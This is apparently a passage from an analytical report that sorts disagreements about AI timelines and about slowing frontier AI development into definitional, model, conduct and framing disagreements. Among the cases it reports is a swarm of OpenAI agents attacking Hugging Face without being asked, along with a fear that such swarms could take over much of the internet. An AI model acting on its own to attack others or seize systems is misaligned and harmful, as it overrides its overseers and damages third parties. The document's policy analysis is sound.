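The larger disagreement is probably about what follows from such progress. METR (2025) observed that people disagreed significantly about how to interpret measurements of AI's ability to do AI research. In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to forecast the consequences under several hypothetical conditions. This is close to the second and third steps of the tagging procedure, because everyone starts from the same supposed facts, so any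 difference in the answers must come from something else, most likely the forecasters' models.

The dispute therefore gets definitional and model tags.

#### In the Walker matrix

Suppose a civil servant who has to plan for advanced AI enters the question in a Walker matrix:

| Location | Uncertainty | Level | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Which event the date refers to | Scenario | No good choice |
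| Model structure | Whether automated coding would speed up the rest of AI research, and then other work | Scenario | Epistemic |
| Inputs: driving forces | Future spending on computing power; laws that slow development | Scenario | Both |
| Inputs: system data | Time horizons of current models | Statistical for short tasks, recognised ignorance for very long ones | Epistemic |
| Parameters | How long a time horizon an automated coder needs | Scenario | Epistemic |
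| Model outcome | The date | Statistical if the experts' percentages count as probabilities, otherwise scenario | Both |

The matrix usefully separates doubts about measurement from doubts about what the measurements imply. The first row fits poorly, though, because the choice of event doesn't vary the way weather does, and each group knows which event it means. The later version of the matrix would call this ambiguity, but its levels also fit ambiguity poorly.

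The gap between the forecasters doesn't fit the civil servant's matrix either. Kokotajlo might be fairly sure that automated coding would have a large effect, and a survey participant might be fairly sure that it would have a small one, but the matrix would show only that the effect is uncertain.

The survey's wording causes another problem, because it asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. A participant could expect AGI in 2040 but think the panel won't agree that it exists until 2045. The answers therefore combine uncertainty about the technology with uncertainty about the panel's future opinion, and none of the locations suits the second kind well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's introduction to the panel noted that this kind of framing had led to an error in an earlier report, which the institute corrected.

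A second analyst might add a tag for expected conduct, because laws could delay AGI. But small delays would explain little of the gap. Lifland estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, and five months is only about 2% of a 20-year gap. The tag would make more sense if the survey participants expected a long international slowdown, so the analyst would have to check their reasons.

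### Should frontier AI development slow down?

The last dispute is about what companies and governments should do with the most capable models. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they should slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, and thought even an extra year or two for safety work would greatly reduce the danger.

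Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed. According to *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026), he said each company already had the responsibility, incentive and ability to move at a safe pace. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking anyone else to wait. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also supported independent evaluators and expected users to avoid AI that didn't follow their instructions.

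President Trump rejected the idea more bluntly. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports that he claimed AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that only China is happy about the opposition to AI. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he also called the companies' warnings "a hoax".

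The positions moved during the autumn. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that included speed limits on using AI to improve AI, but he still opposed a pause. He also noted that the White House had agreed with China on an incident hotline and had backed an accord that recommends steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators inside companies.

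#### What "slow down" means

Amodei's plan lets companies keep training models if they take enough time to make them safe. If "slowing down" means holding a model back until it is safe, Zuckerberg already did it with Muse. The two men therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest, but they do disagree about whether companies should coordinate.

Others mean something much stricter. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

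#### What the sides expect to happen

Zuckerberg believes that customers and the threat of lawsuits push companies towards safety. Amodei thinks good practice can spread in a similar way, but that commercial pressure can also drive a race to the bottom. They disagree about how markets affect safety, which is a model disagreement. In principle, researchers could study it by checking whether companies delay risky products when their rivals don't.

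To test Trump's argument about China, the analyst can suppose that China verifiably slowed down by the same amount as the United States. The American lead would survive, so the argument would lose most of its force. Trump might still object, because he has also said that robots won't take over the world. His dispute with Amodei therefore gets tags for both expected conduct and the model. The order affects which looks more important, because if either China's conduct or Trump's disbelief in the danger changed first, the other might appear to be the only obstacle.

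The clearest disagreement is between Amodei and Lifland, because both want to slow AI development and make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. They disagree about how long safety research will take (a model disagreement) and probably about how China would respond to a pause (a disagreement about expected conduct).

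#### The tags and their alternatives

| Tag | Reason | How a second analyst might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "Slowing down" can mean delaying one product, coordinating an industry or banning a technology | These are different policies, so people may be choosing between them rather than misunderstanding each other |
| Model | People disagree about the danger, the effect of markets and how long safety research will take | Part of this could be data, since Amodei also claims that progress has sped up since the summer |
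| Expected conduct | The cost of slowing down depends on what rivals and China do | Trump may care about being ahead for its own sake, which would be a value |
| Framing | Trump asks who will win, while Amodei asks how to build AI safely | Trump may ask about winning only because he doesn't believe in the danger |

This dispute gets no data tag because none of these statements denies the attack on Hugging Face. It gets no value tag either, because no participant says how many deaths from delayed cures a given reduction in risk would justify. Values may well be involved, since slower progress could delay cures, and Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

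Casar's position is also hard to tag from his words alone. He wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". He might drop his objection if researchers showed they could control such a system, which would make this a model disagreement. Or he might think that nobody should build a machine that surpasses people, however well they control it. An interviewer could find out by asking whether he would still want the ban if the control problem were solved.

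Part of the argument is about Amodei's motives rather than AI, and no tag covers motives. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks suggested that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. Even if that were true, Amodei could still be right about the danger.
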